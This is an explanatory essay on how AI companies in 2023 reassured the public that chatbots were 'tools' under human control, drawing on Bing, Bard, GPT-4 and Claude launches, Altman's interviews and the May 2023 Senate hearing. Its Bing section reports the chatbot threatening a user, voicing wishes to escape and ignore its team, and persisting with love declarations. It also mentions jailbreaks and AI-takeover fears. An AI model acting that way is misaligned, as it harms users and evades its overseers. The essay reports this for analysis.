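# "A tool, not a creature": how AI developers reassured the public about human control in 2023

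## Chatbots and the fears about them in early 2023

In 2023 the heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies told senators, journalists and customers that their chatbots were tools under human control. A chatbot is a computer program, such as ChatGPT, that people can converse with in ordinary language. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, called the technology "a tool, not a creature". A related slogan, aimed at workers, was that AI would not replace them but a person using AI would. These speakers were responding to specific fears about products that most of their listeners had known for a few months at most.

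OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by January 2023 it had more than 100 million users, according to Shani Murray (2023) of the University of California, Irvine. Microsoft, which had reportedly invested $10 billion in OpenAI, added the company's technology to its Bing search engine on 7 February. Google was preparing a rival chatbot, Bard. *I, Robot* (2023), an episode of the New York public radio programme On the Media, gives a fair sample of the news that followed. Goldman Sachs had estimated that AI could replace 300 million full-time jobs, and fake pictures of a former president in police custody had circulated.

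### How a chatbot produced a reply

Each of these products ran on a large language model, such as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces a reply by predicting one piece of text after another. In training, it predicts what comes next in a passage, and an algorithm then adjusts its internal numbers to make the right continuation slightly more probable. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind these models, told On the Media that the model turns each word or fragment into a vector, a long list of numbers. Words with similar meanings get similar lists.

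Microsoft published an unusually plain account of what happened when somebody used the result, in Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023). With the prediction step filled in, the sequence ran like this:

1. A person typed a message and sent it.
2. Microsoft's software assembled the input for the model: the message, the recent conversation, a set of standing instructions from the company (Microsoft's name for these was the "metaprompt") and the top results of a web search.
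3. The model gave a probability to every piece of text that might come next. The software picked one of the likelier pieces, added it to the end, and ran the model again on the slightly longer text.
4. When the model produced a marker for the end of the reply, the software stopped. Nothing more ran in that conversation until the person sent another message.

The model kept no memory between messages. It appeared to remember because the software sent it the recent conversation again each time, which matters for what went wrong at Bing. Bing also took a few small steps that no user had spelled out, running one or more web searches before it answered. But each exchange began with a person's message and ended with text on a screen.

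A model trained only to predict text may answer a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. So OpenAI paid people to write sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then to rank alternative replies from best to worst. It trained a second model to predict the rankings and used that model's scores to adjust the first one, making the kinds of replies people ranked highly more likely. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. ChatGPT's courteous and rather confident manner came largely from this process, and nobody wrote it down as a set of rules for the program to look up.

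The ratings rewarded replies that people liked, and people do not always notice when a reply is false. Nitasha Tiku, a technology reporter at the Washington Post, told On the Media that the models were "above all, designed to sound plausible". She pointed out that a chatbot gave no warning when it recommended a list of books that did not exist. Microsoft also added classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to flag harmful messages and replies. Bing could then withhold its answer or steer the user to another topic. Developers could thus make some replies likelier and block others afterwards, but none of these methods fixed in advance what the next reply would be.

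### Why people took it for a someone

Anthropomorphism is the habit of attributing human feelings, intentions or understanding to something that may lack them. People readily do this with programs that converse, and by 2023 computer scientists had known this for more than fifty years. Between 1964 and 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built ELIZA, which IEEE Spectrum describes as the first chatbot. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in his paper *ELIZA* that key words in a sentence triggered the program's rules for breaking it up. A sentence containing "mother", for instance, could prompt a question about the user's family.

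People confided in it anyway. In an account by Richard Wallace, reproduced on a Seton Hill University page, Weizenbaum told his secretary that he could read the logs of everyone's conversations, and she was outraged at the invasion of her privacy. Weizenbaum was shocked that people would reveal personal information to such a simple program. The story is second-hand and concerns only one secretary, though Wallace mentions similar incidents.

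ELIZA had a few pages of rules, and its author could trace any reply to the rule behind it. No one could do this with the chatbots of 2023, which were far more fluent and wrote "I" and "I feel". They had learned from text by people, who write constantly about their moods and families. When Tiku tried LaMDA, the model behind Google's Bard, its replies mentioned its mother and a feeling in the pit of its stomach. She knew what she was dealing with but still found herself forgetting it, and she felt like a reporter trying to get a good quote from a source. If a specialist could forget, a warning label was unlikely to protect everyone else.

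### Bing and the New York Times

Within days of its launch, the new Bing chatbot was insisting to some testers that the year was 2022 and telling them to change their attitude when they corrected it. On 14 February a user named Marvin von Hagen, who had published some of the chatbot's confidential instructions, posted a reply in which Bing called him a potential threat and said its rules mattered more than not harming him. Stratechery (2023), a technology newsletter, carried the exchange and also described attempts to reproduce such stories, in which typing the same prompts never seemed to work.

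The conversation that made the front page was a two-hour exchange with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times. *‘I want to be alive 😈’* (Pringle, 2023) goes through the transcript. Roose asked whether the chatbot had a "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of a person that stays hidden. The replies then expressed wishes to be free, to be alive, to escape the chat window and to ignore the team that ran Bing. They also listed destructive acts such as hacking websites and deleting data. Later replies revealed a "secret", that the chatbot's real name was Sydney (Microsoft's internal code name for the project), and declared love for Roose. When he answered that he was happily married, Bing's output contradicted him, and it returned to the theme of love when he tried to change the subject. Roose had trouble sleeping that night.

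Microsoft had offered an explanation for Bing's odd behaviour the evening before Roose's column appeared, in a post that GeekWire quoted at length. The company called Bing "a tool to better understand and make sense of the world" and traced the problem to sessions of 15 or more questions, in which it said the model could become confused about which question it was answering. It added that the model tended to reflect the tone of the messages it received. This fits the mechanism described above. The software returned the recent conversation to the model as input, so a long talk about hidden desires made more such talk the likely continuation, and a page of love declarations probably made another even more likely. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, compared the exchange to improvised theatre, where a performer takes up whatever premise a partner offers.

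On this account, the transcript is weak evidence that Bing had an inner self. Roose had introduced the idea of a hidden self, and the training text contains many stories about machines that want to be free. Bing also could not carry out the acts on its list, such as hacking websites, because the product gave the model only a search engine and a text box. The episode is better evidence that Microsoft could not fully predict the chatbot's behavior, even with extensive testing. Microsoft had begun testing GPT-4 in the late summer of 2022, with experts who deliberately tried to provoke harmful replies, and had run many further rounds on Bing itself. Yet in its second week the chatbot behaved in a way that its makers plainly did not intend, and Roose could not talk it into stopping.

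Microsoft quickly imposed a crude remedy, which it announced to early users in a short notice, *The new Bing & Edge*. Users could have 50 exchanges a day, and after every 5 they had to clear the history and start a new conversation. Only about 1 per cent of conversations had run to 50 messages or more, so most people lost little. Microsoft soon raised the limit to six exchanges per conversation and added a switch between "precise", "balanced" and "creative" tones. GeekWire's reporter, who used Bing daily, thought the press had made too much of unusual cases, and Microsoft reported that 71 per cent of users had given its answers a thumbs-up. The reporter was probably right about the product, but that hardly affected the public mood, because millions of people had by then read reports that a chatbot wanted to be alive.

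### The letter asking for a pause

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its early signatories included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. More than a thousand people had signed by the end of the month, and the total later passed 31,000.

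The letter's signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every important developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not agree on one quickly. People often remember the letter as a demand to stop AI, but the signatories did not ask anyone to withdraw ChatGPT or GPT-4, and they wrote that they did not mean a pause on AI development in general. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write shared safety rules, checked by independent audits, that would make a system safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked policymakers for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, marks to identify synthetic text and images, public money for safety research, and liability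 for harm that AI causes. No major laboratory adopted the pause.

The letter's wording was more widely repeated than its request. The signatories described a race to build "digital minds" that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". They asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace humans, and whether to automate away all jobs, including the fulfilling ones. The evidence for these fears in March 2023 was uneven. Bing's recent behaviour was evidence that a developer could fail to predict its own product, but not that humans would lose control of civilisation, a fear that concerned later systems. Calling the models "minds" also assumed that they had minds, which the Bing transcript leaves open.

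In early May Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely. In a clip played later that month on On the Media's *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, he said people should worry about "how we stop these things getting control over us". Will Oremus of the Washington Post explained on the same programme that one camp feared AI would become too smart, while another feared that present systems were too dumb for the jobs people would give them, such as answering medical questions. Some critics accepted the word "tool". Wozniak called AI a more powerful tool, one that people would use for "really evil purposes". The word reassures only people who fear the machine itself, because people can still use a tool to do harm.

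### Tools, agents and five senses of control

By early 2023, writers on AI risk had been arguing about tools for a decade. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a 2012 critique of a charity that worked on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people do), Holden Karnofsky distinguished "tool" AI from "agent" AI. His example of a tool was Google Maps. Both kinds of program calculate which action would best serve some measure, such as the shortest journey, but a tool displays the answer for a person to use or discard, whereas an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought tools much safer, because a program that only reports has no reason to deceive anyone and a person can inspect its reasoning before anything happens. The main reply was that people would turn tools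 into agents. Some of those he talked to expected developers to do this to gain power and outpace their rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore safety theory, and that the remedy was security against such people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), observed that most software already acts without human approval, because requiring it usually does more harm than good. Cars apply stability control automatically, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. He also doubted that displaying a result was a sufficient safeguard. If a program proposes a DNA sequence that will cure cancer and no human can check the claim, the person who approves it has to take it on trust. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, wrote that he had once guessed this distinction was why experts seemed unworried about AI, but that he no longer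 believed they had such a reason.

Karnofsky's line is about what a program does with its answer. Altman's claim that a chatbot is not a "creature" is about whether it is a being with aims, feelings or a will of its own. A program with no feelings can still take a long series of actions that nobody directs step by step, so Altman's claim can be true without settling how much control people have over a chatbot.

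"Human control" is itself at least five different things, and Bing in February 2023 had them in different measure:

- A person starts the system. This held for Bing without exception, since every reply needed a message.
- A person directs it, so that it does what the user or developer wants. This held most of the time, and failed when Roose tried to change the subject.
- A person can predict it. Microsoft could say roughly what Bing would do in a short search session. It did not foresee Sydney.
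- A person can correct or stop it. Roose could close the window, and Microsoft changed the product within days.
- A person answers for it when it does harm. This was unsettled. Microsoft advised users to rely on their own judgement and check the sources, while the signatories of the pause letter wanted liability for the harm AI causes.

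## Launch posts and first interviews, January to April 2023

Altman made his remark about tools and creatures on a podcast on 20 March 2023, while he and his host were discussing which pronoun to use for a chatbot. Five days earlier, in a discussion of machines that plot to take over the world, he had told ABC News that the technology was in human control. Neither statement appears in the companies' launch posts, which were written for customers and developers.

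### Google picks its words

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced Bard on 6 February, the day before Microsoft launched the new Bing. In *An important next step on our AI journey* (2023) he called it an "experimental conversational AI service". He then asked employees to spend two to four hours each improving it, and Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice-president in charge of search, sent them rules for rewriting Bard's answers. According to Search Engine Land, a trade news site, staff were to respond "in first person" and sound "polite, casual and approachable". But Raghavan told them not to describe Bard as a person, imply emotion or claim human-like experiences. Euronews (2023) thought Google was keen to draw a line between reality and robots for its users, but first-person answers made this harder because readers tend to imagine a speaker behind the word "I".

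Altman used the word "tools" that month too. Mollman (2023) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman frets over ‘potentially scary’ A.I. tools* that, on the weekend after Roose's column about Bing, Altman tweeted that current AI tools "aren't very scary" but that potentially scary ones might not be far off. He used the word in passing, while discussing how dangerous the products were rather than what kind of thing they were.

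At a Google staff meeting on 2 March, an employee asked why search should be the first big use of a model that was bad at facts. Jack Krawczyk, who led the Bard product, replied that Bard was "not search". A second Fortune article, Mollman's *Google's head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (2023), quotes him calling it "a collaborative A.I. service" and a "creative companion". "Companion" is an odd choice a couple of weeks after the company had told staff not to describe Bard as a person. Krawczyk also conceded that Google could not stop people from using Bard like search. He was reassuring colleagues about accuracy after a factual error in Bard's first public demonstration had sent the share price down sharply. Nobody in the reported exchange asked whether the program had a will of its own.

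### Three products in eight days

OpenAI and Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had founded, both launched models on 14 March. OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-4* reads like a short technical report. OpenAI called the model a "large multimodal model", meaning it accepted images as well as text. It used the word "tool" for GPT-4 only in the closing paragraph, where it looked forward to the model becoming a "valuable tool" for improving people's lives.

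OpenAI was fairly frank about GPT-4's limits. It said the model was "not fully reliable", invented facts, made reasoning errors and could be "confidently wrong". The company advised great care where the stakes were high, such as having a person review the output or not using the model at all. More than 50 experts had tried to provoke harmful behaviour before the launch. OpenAI measured GPT-4 as 82 per cent less likely than its predecessor to answer forbidden requests, but users could still get round the rules.

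The launch post contains no general claim about human control, only narrower ones about steering and prediction. Developers could set the model's style and task in a "system message", standing instructions much like Microsoft's metaprompt. OpenAI admitted that these messages were also the easiest way to "jailbreak" the model, or get it to break its rules. Its engineers had also forecast GPT-4's final loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from models trained with one ten-thousandth of the computing power. That was impressive, but loss is an average over a large body of text, so forecasting it well does not make it possible to predict what the model will write to a particular person. OpenAI conceded that some capabilities were still hard to predict.

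Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023) is more promotional. It called Claude a "next-generation AI assistant", and "assistant" is also a word for a human employee. Anthropic claimed "a high degree of reliability and predictability", and reported that early customers found Claude less likely to produce harmful outputs and "more steerable". Anthropic said users could also direct its personality, tone and behaviour. Several customers Anthropic quoted praised Claude for seeming human. The head of a tutoring company, for example, had wanted an experience "at the level of a true tutor or teacher".

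Anthropic named no limits and gave no measurements to support its claim of predictability. A month earlier, Bing had surprised Microsoft despite long testing. Of the three launch posts, Anthropic's makes the strongest promise about directing a system and predicting it, two of the five senses of control, but offers the least evidence.

Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain a week later. In *Try Bard and share your feedback*, Google vice-presidents Sissie Hsiao and Eli Collins (2023) called it "an early experiment that lets you collaborate with generative AI". They also described a large language model as a "prediction engine", which was the plainest account of the product in any of the launch posts.

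They illustrated the limits with one of Bard's mistakes. When asked to suggest easy indoor plants, it had confidently given the wrong scientific name for one of them. Google's safeguards included a cap on the number of exchanges in a conversation, which was also Microsoft's remedy for Bing. Bard often offered several drafts of a reply, which gave users a modest but real form of direction because they could pick one as a starting point.

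The word "experiment" was useful to Google because people expect experiments to go wrong. Krawczyk had used the same idea when staff complained about the demonstration, telling them that Bard had not launched and that Google was still testing it. Google still called Bard an experiment in an overview it revised in October 2023. "Collaborate", however, suggested a person, since people usually collaborate with somebody. Hsiao and Collins joked that Bard had helped to write their post and had reminded them to eat their vegetables. The joke was harmless, but in making it they slipped from a sober explanation into talking about Bard as a colleague.

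### The ABC interview

On 15 March, the day after GPT-4 came out, Altman spoke to Rebecca Jarvis of ABC News. Good Morning America published a written account, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023). Altman said people should be happy that OpenAI was "a little bit scared of this". He worried about large-scale disinformation, cyberattacks, and changes to jobs that might come in less than ten years.

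One fear he did not share was that AI would need no humans, make its own decisions and plot world domination. "It waits for someone to give it an input," he said, calling it a tool "very much in human control".

The first remark seems to be his reason for the second, but it supports a narrower conclusion well. ChatGPT did wait for input and produced only text on a screen, which left little opportunity for plotting, so the remark was a fair answer to the fear that the chatbot of March 2023 would take over. But waiting for input shows only that a person starts the system. Roose could not get Bing to stop talking about love, even though it had waited for every one of his messages.

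ChatGPT also waited for input because of how the product was designed, more than because of the model inside it. A programmer can write software that feeds a model its next input automatically, and eight days after the interview OpenAI announced plug-ins that connected ChatGPT to other companies' services.

Altman then said he was worried about other developers who would leave out some of OpenAI's safety limits. He said society had "a limited amount of time" to work out how to react and regulate. Vladimir Putin had said in 2017 that the leader in AI would probably rule the world, a remark Altman called chilling. He hoped instead for systems that everybody could use and that would become "an amplifier of human will". Malicious users would want such an amplifier too, so on Altman's own account human control was both a safeguard and a source of danger.

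OpenAI did not describe its models consistently that day, and a viewer could have thought of them as a tool, a co-pilot or something that was learning to see. Altman called the models "a reasoning engine, not a fact database" and told viewers not to use them as a primary source of accurate information. He and his team also wanted people to think of ChatGPT as a "co-pilot". Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told ABC that the company wanted its models to "see and understand the world more like we do".

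### "A tool and not a creature"

Podcast host Lex Fridman recorded his interview with Altman the following Monday. It ran for well over two hours, and the famous phrase came near the end, in a part that the outline on the podcast's website labels "Anthropomorphism". The wording below comes from The Singju Post's unofficial transcript, *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*.

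Fridman asked Altman what he would first ask an AGI, referring to it as "her, him, it". Altman said he had never felt any pronoun other than "it" towards OpenAI's systems, and wondered why most other people were different. Fridman said he always went for "him" or "her" and anthropomorphised "aggressively", as most humans do. Altman replied that it was really important to educate people "that this is a tool and not a creature".

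Fridman partly agreed, but he thought society would also have room for creatures, with hard lines between them and tools. Altman was happy for people to think and talk about something as a creature if it was one, but he said it was "dangerous to project creatureness onto a tool".

Fridman then objected on practical grounds that giving a tool some of the qualities of a creature could make it more usable, if the designer was open about it and did it well. The objection had some merit, since Altman had said earlier in the interview that ChatGPT's usability, including its conversational interface, mattered more than the underlying model. Altman now accepted that some lifelike features of an interface might work, but wanted to be "pretty careful".

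Fridman guessed that the worry was emotional manipulation, which a more lifelike product could do better. Altman's main reason for the advice was more mundane. He said people would believe the system was doing something it was not, or would "rely on it for something that it's not capable of". His concern was that users would trust an answer too much because it seems to come from somebody who understands the question, not that a machine would escape human control.

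Neither man considered the matter settled. When Fridman brought up romantic chatbots, Altman said they didn't interest him but he understood why others liked them. He conceded that he might love a robot dog that ran on GPT-4. He also thought the way GPT-4 spoke to people would matter a great deal, "even for a very tool-like thing".

Altman was less certain about GPT-4 than the phrase "a tool, not a creature" suggests. When Fridman asked whether it was conscious, Altman answered "I think no, but", and they went on to discuss how anyone would know. He described a test that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had once proposed to him. Developers would train a model on text from which they had carefully removed every mention of consciousness or subjective experience. They would then describe to it several things absent from its training, including the experience of being conscious. If the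 model failed to recognise the others but immediately recognised this one, Altman said, that would shift his view somewhat. The test removes the obvious explanation for a chatbot's talk of feelings, which is that it has read a great deal of such talk. Altman did not say that anyone had run it.

### What Altman told Fridman about control

Earlier in the podcast, Altman touched on all five senses of human control, though he did not separate them. On who starts and directs the system, he was excited by a tool that people used "in this feedback loop" rather than one that "goes off and does its own thing". He hoped AI would be "an extension of human will" and said people were certainly using it that way. He wanted users to have a lot of control within very broad bounds, and he thought they resorted to jailbreaks because OpenAI had not yet worked out how to give them that control.

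Altman was less confident about predicting what a model would do. OpenAI could forecast a model's general level of ability before training it, which he found remarkable. But on whether the company understood everything about why a model did one thing and not another, he said, "Certainly not." He also expected the public to discover strengths and weaknesses in each new model that OpenAI could never have found by itself. He used this to argue for releasing models early, while mistakes would do little harm, but it amounts to an admission that OpenAI did not know in advance everything its models would do.

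His surest answers were about stopping the system and answering for it. Asked about an off switch, he joked about a red button and his backpack, then said that OpenAI could "absolutely take a model back off the internet". And he placed the responsibility on the company:

> "I think the tools themselves can't have responsibility in the way I understand it."

He said that everyone at OpenAI carried some of that burden, and that the tool would do harm as well as tremendous good. The word "tool" was useful here because a company that calls its product a tool cannot easily blame the product.

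Altman also used the phrase "a tool very much in my control" in this interview, after complaining that he disliked being scolded by a computer. He recalled a story, which he was not sure was true, that Steve Jobs had put a handle on the first iMac because nobody should trust a computer they could not throw out of a window. Control here had a more everyday meaning, the customer's feeling that a product does what he asks and does not lecture him. OpenAI could strengthen that feeling without making ChatGPT any more predictable.

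### Pichai on 60 Minutes

On 16 April the CBS programme 60 Minutes broadcast Scott Pelley's interview with Pichai about Bard. Pichai said people in the field spoke of a "black box". He said they did not fully understand the models and could not always tell why one had given a particular answer or got something wrong, though they had some ideas and were getting better at it. Pelley asked why Google had released something it did not fully understand. Pichai answered that he did not think people fully understood how a human mind worked either.

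Altman had admitted much the same thing to Fridman, but the two chief executives reassured the public in different ways. On ABC, Altman compared the technology to a tool that waits for its user, while Pichai compared it to the human mind. Pichai's analogy is rather weak. People trust one another without understanding brains because courts and employers can hold a person to account, and because they have long experience of how other people behave, whereas Bard had been open to the public for less than four weeks.

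People can control something without knowing how it works. Doctors used anaesthetics safely for generations before anyone could explain them, because they had tested the doses and watched the patients. But Pichai's admission does undermine any claim to know beforehand what a model will say.

On the same programme, James Manyika, another Google executive, told Pelley that the models were not sentient. He said they could look as though somebody was behind them because they had learned from what sentient beings wrote. Altman took the same position and explained it better.

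### Three separate claims

The statements of these months contain three claims, which the speakers often made in the same breath:

1. What the thing is: a tool, a prediction engine, not a creature.
2. Who starts and directs it: it waits for an input, and people are in control.
3. How people should talk about it: as "it", without treating a tool as if it were a creature.

The first two are descriptions, which are true or false whatever anyone calls the product. Observers can check who starts and directs a system by watching what it does and who can stop it. It will be harder to settle what the system is, as the talk of Sutskever's test suggests. The third is advice, and defending it means arguing that people who follow it will be better off.

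Whether something is a tool or a creature also doesn't determine whether people can control it. A guide dog is a creature under very good control, while the author of a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, may be unable to stop it. So Altman's remark to Fridman that AI was "a tool and not a creature" was not a promise of control, even if a listener took it as one. He had made that promise on ABC, for a different reason.

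Fridman's objection applies only to the advice. He could accept that ChatGPT was a tool and still think people would get more out of it if it behaved a little like a creature. Altman's reply about misplaced reliance is sensible but incomplete. People also rely too much on things because they are tools, expecting a machine to be as accurate as a calculator. The Google employee who questioned Krawczyk worried that people would take a chatbot for a search engine, a mistake that doesn't come from thinking the program is alive.

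Altman spoke of educating people, which puts the responsibility on the public. But developers decide whether a chatbot has a name, writes "I" and sounds warm, and those choices probably shape what users think they are talking to more than a slogan does. Google's February email went to people who could change the product, but it told them to write in the first person.

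## The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified under oath to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. When a senator asked about jobs, he repeated almost word for word the line about tools and creatures that he had used in March in a conversation about pronouns. Over nearly three hours, witnesses and senators also called AI a tool while discussing elections, lawsuits, licences and search warrants, and they did not always mean the same thing by it.

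Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, who chaired the hearing, opened it by playing a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken by software that had cloned his voice from his speeches. He said Congress had failed to act in time on social media and now faced the same choice over AI. Many of the questions that followed drew on this comparison. Altman testified alongside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University who had long criticised the methods behind chatbots.

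Hendrix (2023) published a rush transcript of the hearing, *Transcript*, on the website Tech Policy Press the same day and told readers to check quotations against the video. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) is the official record. The two differ in a few important words, including some in the "tool, not a creature" sentence.

### Jobs and the "biggest nightmare"

Blumenthal first asked whether independent laboratories should publish something like nutrition labels for AI models. Altman liked the idea. He thought users understood that chatbots made mistakes and that the answers had to be checked, but he worried that people would use their own judgement less as the models improved. He had told Fridman that much the same worry about misplaced reliance was why he avoided talking about AI as a creature.

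Blumenthal then read out Altman's 2015 warning that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He suggested that Altman might have meant the loss of jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was. This was an odd reading of a sentence about human survival, and it gave Altman an easier question to answer.

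Altman said he expected AI to have a significant effect on jobs, though he thought nobody could predict it well, and he believed that better jobs would follow. He said it was "important to understand and think about GPT-4 as a tool, not a creature", and that the two were easy to confuse. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he added that it was a tool people have "a great deal of control over, in how they use it". He said GPT-4 was good at "tasks, not jobs", and that people were already using it to do their own jobs more efficiently. But he also said it would "entirely automate away some jobs" while creating others that OpenAI believed would be much better.

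In Hendrix's version, people have control "over and how they use it". The "and" makes Altman seem to promise control over the system itself as well as its use, while the "in" of the official wording limits his claim to people choosing what to do with it. The official wording is easier to defend, because anyone using GPT-4 in May 2023 could decide whether to ask it something, what to ask and what to do with the reply, but not what the reply would be.

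Altman had also changed the subject from superhuman machines to GPT-4. Blumenthal had quoted his 2015 warning about a machine that nobody had yet built, and calling a present-day chatbot a tool did not answer it. Altman never said that the superhuman machine would be a tool.

As an answer about jobs, "a tool, not a creature" is less reassuring than it sounds, because tools have long eliminated jobs. Altman probably meant that a creature could take a worker's place, whereas a tool needs a worker to use it, but one driver with a combine harvester does the work of a large gang of reapers. "Tasks, not jobs" is a separate and better argument, because a program that does only part of a job leaves the rest to a person, though only later evidence on employment could show how far this held. Tech Brew's *OpenAI CEO to Congress* (2023) reported directly under its headline that GPT-4 would "entirely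 automate away" certain jobs.

### Marcus asks for the worst fear

Montgomery also took the question to be about work. She said AI would change every job and some would "transition away", and she described IBM's pledge to train 30 million people by 2030. Marcus doubted that history was much of a guide. He said new technologies had always brought new professions, but he expected AGI to replace a large fraction of human jobs eventually, perhaps in 50 years.

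He then told the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told them what was. Blumenthal invited Altman to respond. Altman first repeated that he was optimistic about people finding new things to do. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record he then began to say that his worst fears were "that we cause significant", broke off, and started again:

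> "we, the field, the technology, the industry cause significant harm to the world."

Sam Altman told the senators that AI could cause significant harm in many different ways, and that if the technology went wrong it could "go quite wrong".

This answer was franker but still vague. Altman did not say how the harm might come about, and he neither repeated nor withdrew his remark about the survival of humanity. He did list the technology, along with the people who make it, among the possible causes of harm, which does not fit easily with the idea of a tool that does only what somebody uses it for.

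Altman returned to the subject near the end. According to Hendrix, he told Blumenthal that the hearing had rightly spent most of its time on current risks, but that people also needed to discuss the challenges from more capable systems, which were perhaps "not super far" away. Marcus, who often disagreed with OpenAI and was sitting next to Altman, told the senators that Altman's sincerity about those fears was physically apparent.

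### Elections and the single user

Hawley asked whether campaigns or foreign governments might use language models to predict voters' opinions and work out how to sway them. Altman called this one of his greatest concerns, especially the models' ability to persuade people one at a time through "interactive disinformation". He said it would be like Photoshop "but on steroids". Photoshop, he said, had fooled people for a while, until they learned that a picture might be fake.

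Marcus told Hawley that models might change people's opinions directly, perhaps without anyone intending it. He cited a study, not yet peer reviewed, in which opinionated language models had shifted their users' views. A person using such a model still starts the program and tells it what to do, but unlike a tool such as Photoshop, the program also influences what he wants.

Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota said her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in a church in Bloomington, including where voters should go instead. The draft gave a made-up address, 1234 Elm Street. She asked what OpenAI planned to do about false information like this before the coming elections.

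Altman replied that ChatGPT was different from social media, though the comparison was tempting. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he calls it "a tool that a user is using to help generate content more efficiently". He said the user could change the text, test its accuracy or ask for another version. He described ChatGPT as a "single-player experience", although what it wrote could still spread through social media. He added that the model refused some requests and that OpenAI could detect someone producing such tweets in large numbers.

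The distinction between a social network and a chatbot is fair. A social network selects which posts millions of people see, while a chatbot shows its draft to one person, who can discard it. But Klobuchar's staff had not been trying to deceive anyone when ChatGPT generated the false address. Calling ChatGPT a tool made the user responsible for catching the error, and a voter who has to ask where to vote can't easily do that. Klobuchar answered that other platforms would also spread false election information, then moved on to local newspapers.

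### Who pays when a tool does harm

Several senators wanted to know whether an injured person could sue. They asked because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the US law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. Someone slandered on a social network, for example, can sue the author of the post but generally not the network. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina thought the law had gone badly wrong. He described a mother who complained three times to a company that bullies were using its app against her child. She got no response, the child died by suicide, and the family could not sue.

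Marcus gave the main reason for treating chatbots differently, a "fundamental distinction between reproducing content and generating content". A network carries other people's words, whereas ChatGPT composed the false address in Klobuchar's tweet. Altman did not claim the protection of Section 230 either. Dick Durbin of Illinois, chair of the full committee, reminded him that he had agreed on a podcast earlier that year that the law did not apply to generative AI, and asked what could be learned from the law's history.

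Altman said he did not yet know the right answer but that a very new technology needed a new framework. He accepted that companies like his carried much of the responsibility for what they released, but said that "tool users" shared it, along with businesses that built products on top of a model. With Fridman he had placed the burden on OpenAI, but before the senators he shared it with users and other businesses. Calling AI a "tool" is consistent with both positions, because it implies that people are responsible without specifying which people. An injury from a saw, for example, is the carpenter's fault if he was careless, but the manufacturer may be liable if the blade flew off.

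Graham asked Altman, "This tool you've created, if I'm harmed by it, can I sue you?" Altman said this was beyond his legal expertise, though he agreed that companies should have clear responsibility. Graham then asked whether OpenAI's tools should need a licence from a new agency, and Altman said they should.

The transcripts diverge after Graham asked why Altman was so willing. Altman answered that OpenAI had been clear about the downsides as well as the benefits. Hendrix's transcript then has Altman saying "what is the tool", which makes little sense. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Graham interrupts him with "But it's a tool." Graham went on to call it a major tool that a lot of people would use, and Altman replied that it was "a major new technology". The two men were talking over each other, so Altman's use of "technology" instead of "tool" may not be significant, but anyone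 who quotes this exchange as Altman calling AI a tool is attributing Graham's words to him.

Graham then compared AI to a ladder, saying that buyers can sue the maker if a ladder doesn't work and that there are standards for making ladders. Altman said that was why OpenAI agreed with him. For Graham, calling something a tool was a reason to regulate it, since toolmakers are already legally accountable.

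The comparison is useful but makes AI testing sound more advanced than it was. An engineer can load a ladder until it breaks and then set a safe weight. Models were harder to test, as Marcus had explained earlier, because a good score may show only that a model has memorised the answers if the test questions appear in the text it learned from. Outsiders did not know what text GPT-4 had learned from.

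Late in the hearing, Hawley proposed giving people a federal right to sue AI companies. According to Hendrix, Marcus thought lawsuits alone would be too slow, since they could take a decade or more. Montgomery told the senators that AI was "not a shield". She said a company that discriminates in granting credit or hiring is responsible under existing law, whether it used a tool or a person to make the decision.

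### IBM's "just a tool"

Montgomery had used the word differently in her opening statement, to argue that Congress should regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. "AI is just a tool, and tools can serve different purposes," she said, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. IBM called its proposal "precision regulation". The government would have to clearly define the uses most dangerous to people and apply the strictest rules to them. Companies would tell consumers when they were dealing with an AI system, and would test the riskier systems for bias and show the results.

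The law treats kitchen knives similarly. Nobody needs a licence to make one, but stabbing someone is a crime. This approach works well for a program with a single job. A regulator who knows that a program sorts job applications can require its owner to check whether it rejects women more often than men. Montgomery also thought existing regulators could do much of this work, so she told Graham that she did not think the country needed a new agency. He could not understand how anyone could say that about perhaps the most transformative technology ever. She accepted that some products might need a licence and, according to Hendrix's transcript, later agreed with Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency.

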